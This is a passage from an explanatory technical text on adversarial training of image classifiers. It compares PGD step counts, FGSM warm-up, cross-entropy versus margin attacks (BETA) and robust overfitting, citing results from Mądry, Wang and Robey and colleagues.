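They then trained networks with different PGD step sizes, from ε down to ε/8. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and more of the searches in the last epoch of their training had scores near zero. The loss had almost the same distribution for every step size, so it would not have revealed the difference. The paper gives the number of steps per search as 20 in one place and 10 in another. If it was 10, steps of ε/8 were too small to move a pixel across its allowed range, which might explain why they did worst.

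The need for a good search also changed during training. Wang and colleagues compared epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run. Convergence scores, where lower is better, were much lower at epoch 10, so PGD converged easily at first and less well later.

When Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust, even though PGD converges well that early in training. The later PGD searches also converged better, with more than 35% of scores below 0.1, compared with less than 30% when training used PGD from the start.

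They suggest that training on strong attacks too early causes a kind of overfitting. The explanation could also lie in the outer problem, since Liu and colleagues found that raising ε gradually from zero helps too, and both changes make the early training examples easier.

Wang and colleagues used the finding to design a training method that stops PGD on each image as soon as the score reaches a target. The target starts at the level of typical FGSM results and falls linearly to zero shortly before the end of training. They report significantly better robustness than with standard PGD training.

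They also prove a convergence guarantee for the min-max problem, using the score to ensure that the inner search has found an approximate maximiser. This requires further assumptions about the loss, because the lower peak in the one-coordinate example has a perfect score but only half the maximum loss.

### Attack strength in training

The choice between one step and several matters far more than the exact number of steps. The following results are from Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255:

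| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training with a weak search such as FGSM also leaves similar weaknesses in separately trained networks. Mądry and colleagues trained two wide networks with FGSM from different initial weights, then computed PGD examples on one and tested the other on them. Its accuracy was 0.0%, compared with 64.2% when both networks were trained with PGD.

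Training with more than a few search steps brings only small gains. Wang and colleagues found very similar robustness after training with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6, twelve of which can move a pixel across its whole allowed range. Qin and colleagues' results for 4 to 16 steps were similar. But running the same search for longer may keep finding similar local maxima, so a much better search could still have a large effect on training.

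A stronger attack can also make training fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks with PGD, the networks learned to predict one fixed class for every image, although ordinary training would have produced an accurate classifier. Finding inputs with higher loss does not help if the network cannot represent a robust solution.

### Maximising loss and maximising error

A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy can still miss an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the loss being only an upper bound on the classification error. Ordinary training minimises the loss because a small loss guarantees a small error. An attacker who maximises it gets no such guarantee, because the loss can be high where the error is zero.

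Their example compares two possible outputs. With ten classes and a small offset of 0.01, the probabilities are:

| Output | Correct class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who can reach both outputs and maximises cross-entropy chooses A, and so fails to fool the network.

Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise a margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. They prove that if the highest margin over all wrong classes and allowed changes is positive, the change that attains it is an adversarial example, and that if it is negative, none exists. This holds for any network, whereas Gowal and colleagues' similar guarantee for MultiTargeted covered linear classifiers. However, Robey and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker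 finds the global maximum for each class.

The paper's algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs one gradient search per wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. The weight update then lowers the cross-entropy on the image with that change. The paper calls the game non-zero-sum because the attacker and the defender optimise different functions. BETA needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would need 999 on a data set with 1,000 classes.

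Used as an attack, BETA matched AutoAttack's robustness estimates on leading robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. According to Robey, BETA used 30 steps and a single start, while AutoAttack ran four attacks with 100 steps and five restarts. Networks trained with BETA were about as robust as those trained with standard methods.

The more notable difference was in robust overfitting, where accuracy on attacked test images declines late in training. Cevher shows learning curves for training with ten-step PGD and ten-step BETA, both tested with 20-step PGD, and reports no robust overfitting for BETA. Robey and colleagues infer that the wrong surrogate loss causes robust overfitting. The comparison supports this, but BETA also changes which inputs the network trains on and how hard they are, and either could affect overfitting.

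The conclusion that training against the highest cross-entropy guarantees no improvement in robustness goes too far. A network cannot misclassify an input when the cross-entropy is below 0.69, so no adversarial example exists if the true maximum over the perturbation set is below that value. An exact inner search would therefore still give training an upper bound on the worst-case error. However, the bound can be loose, and training may then work on correctly classified outputs with high cross-entropy while misclassified outputs with lower cross-entropy remain. The cross-entropy at the perturbation with the largest margin gives a tighter bound.

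Using two objectives also has a theoretical drawback. Under Danskin's theorem, training can ignore how the worst change moves with the weights only if the attacker maximises the same function that the defender minimises. With BETA, this movement can affect the cross-entropy and add a term to the true gradient. The term vanishes if the worst change is at a corner of an ℓ∞ set and the margin has a non-zero slope in every coordinate, because small weight updates then do not move the worst change.

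The mismatch between loss and error seems to matter little for attacks on networks with standard adversarial training, since Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had almost the same accuracy under Croce and Hein's targeted attack as under their cross-entropy attack.

### What a perfect search would fix

With a perfect global optimiser, updates would not stall on a flat stretch or lower a minor peak while a higher one remains. Training could no longer make adversarial examples hard for the search to find, which is what causes the collapse under single-step training. A worst-case loss below 0.69 at a training image would prove that the network is robust there.

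Ties would remain even if the inner maximisation were perfect, because an optimiser that returns one maximiser gives no information about the others. An optimiser that returned all of them would supply what DDi needs, but the worst perturbation could still jump as the weights change. Perfectly maximising the cross-entropy would still select output A over output B, so the attacker would also have to maximise the margin instead of the cross-entropy.

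Even a perfect search would not give a small network the capacity to be robust, or guarantee robustness on images outside the training set. It might also be a poor choice for the first epochs, when Wang and colleagues got better results from FGSM.
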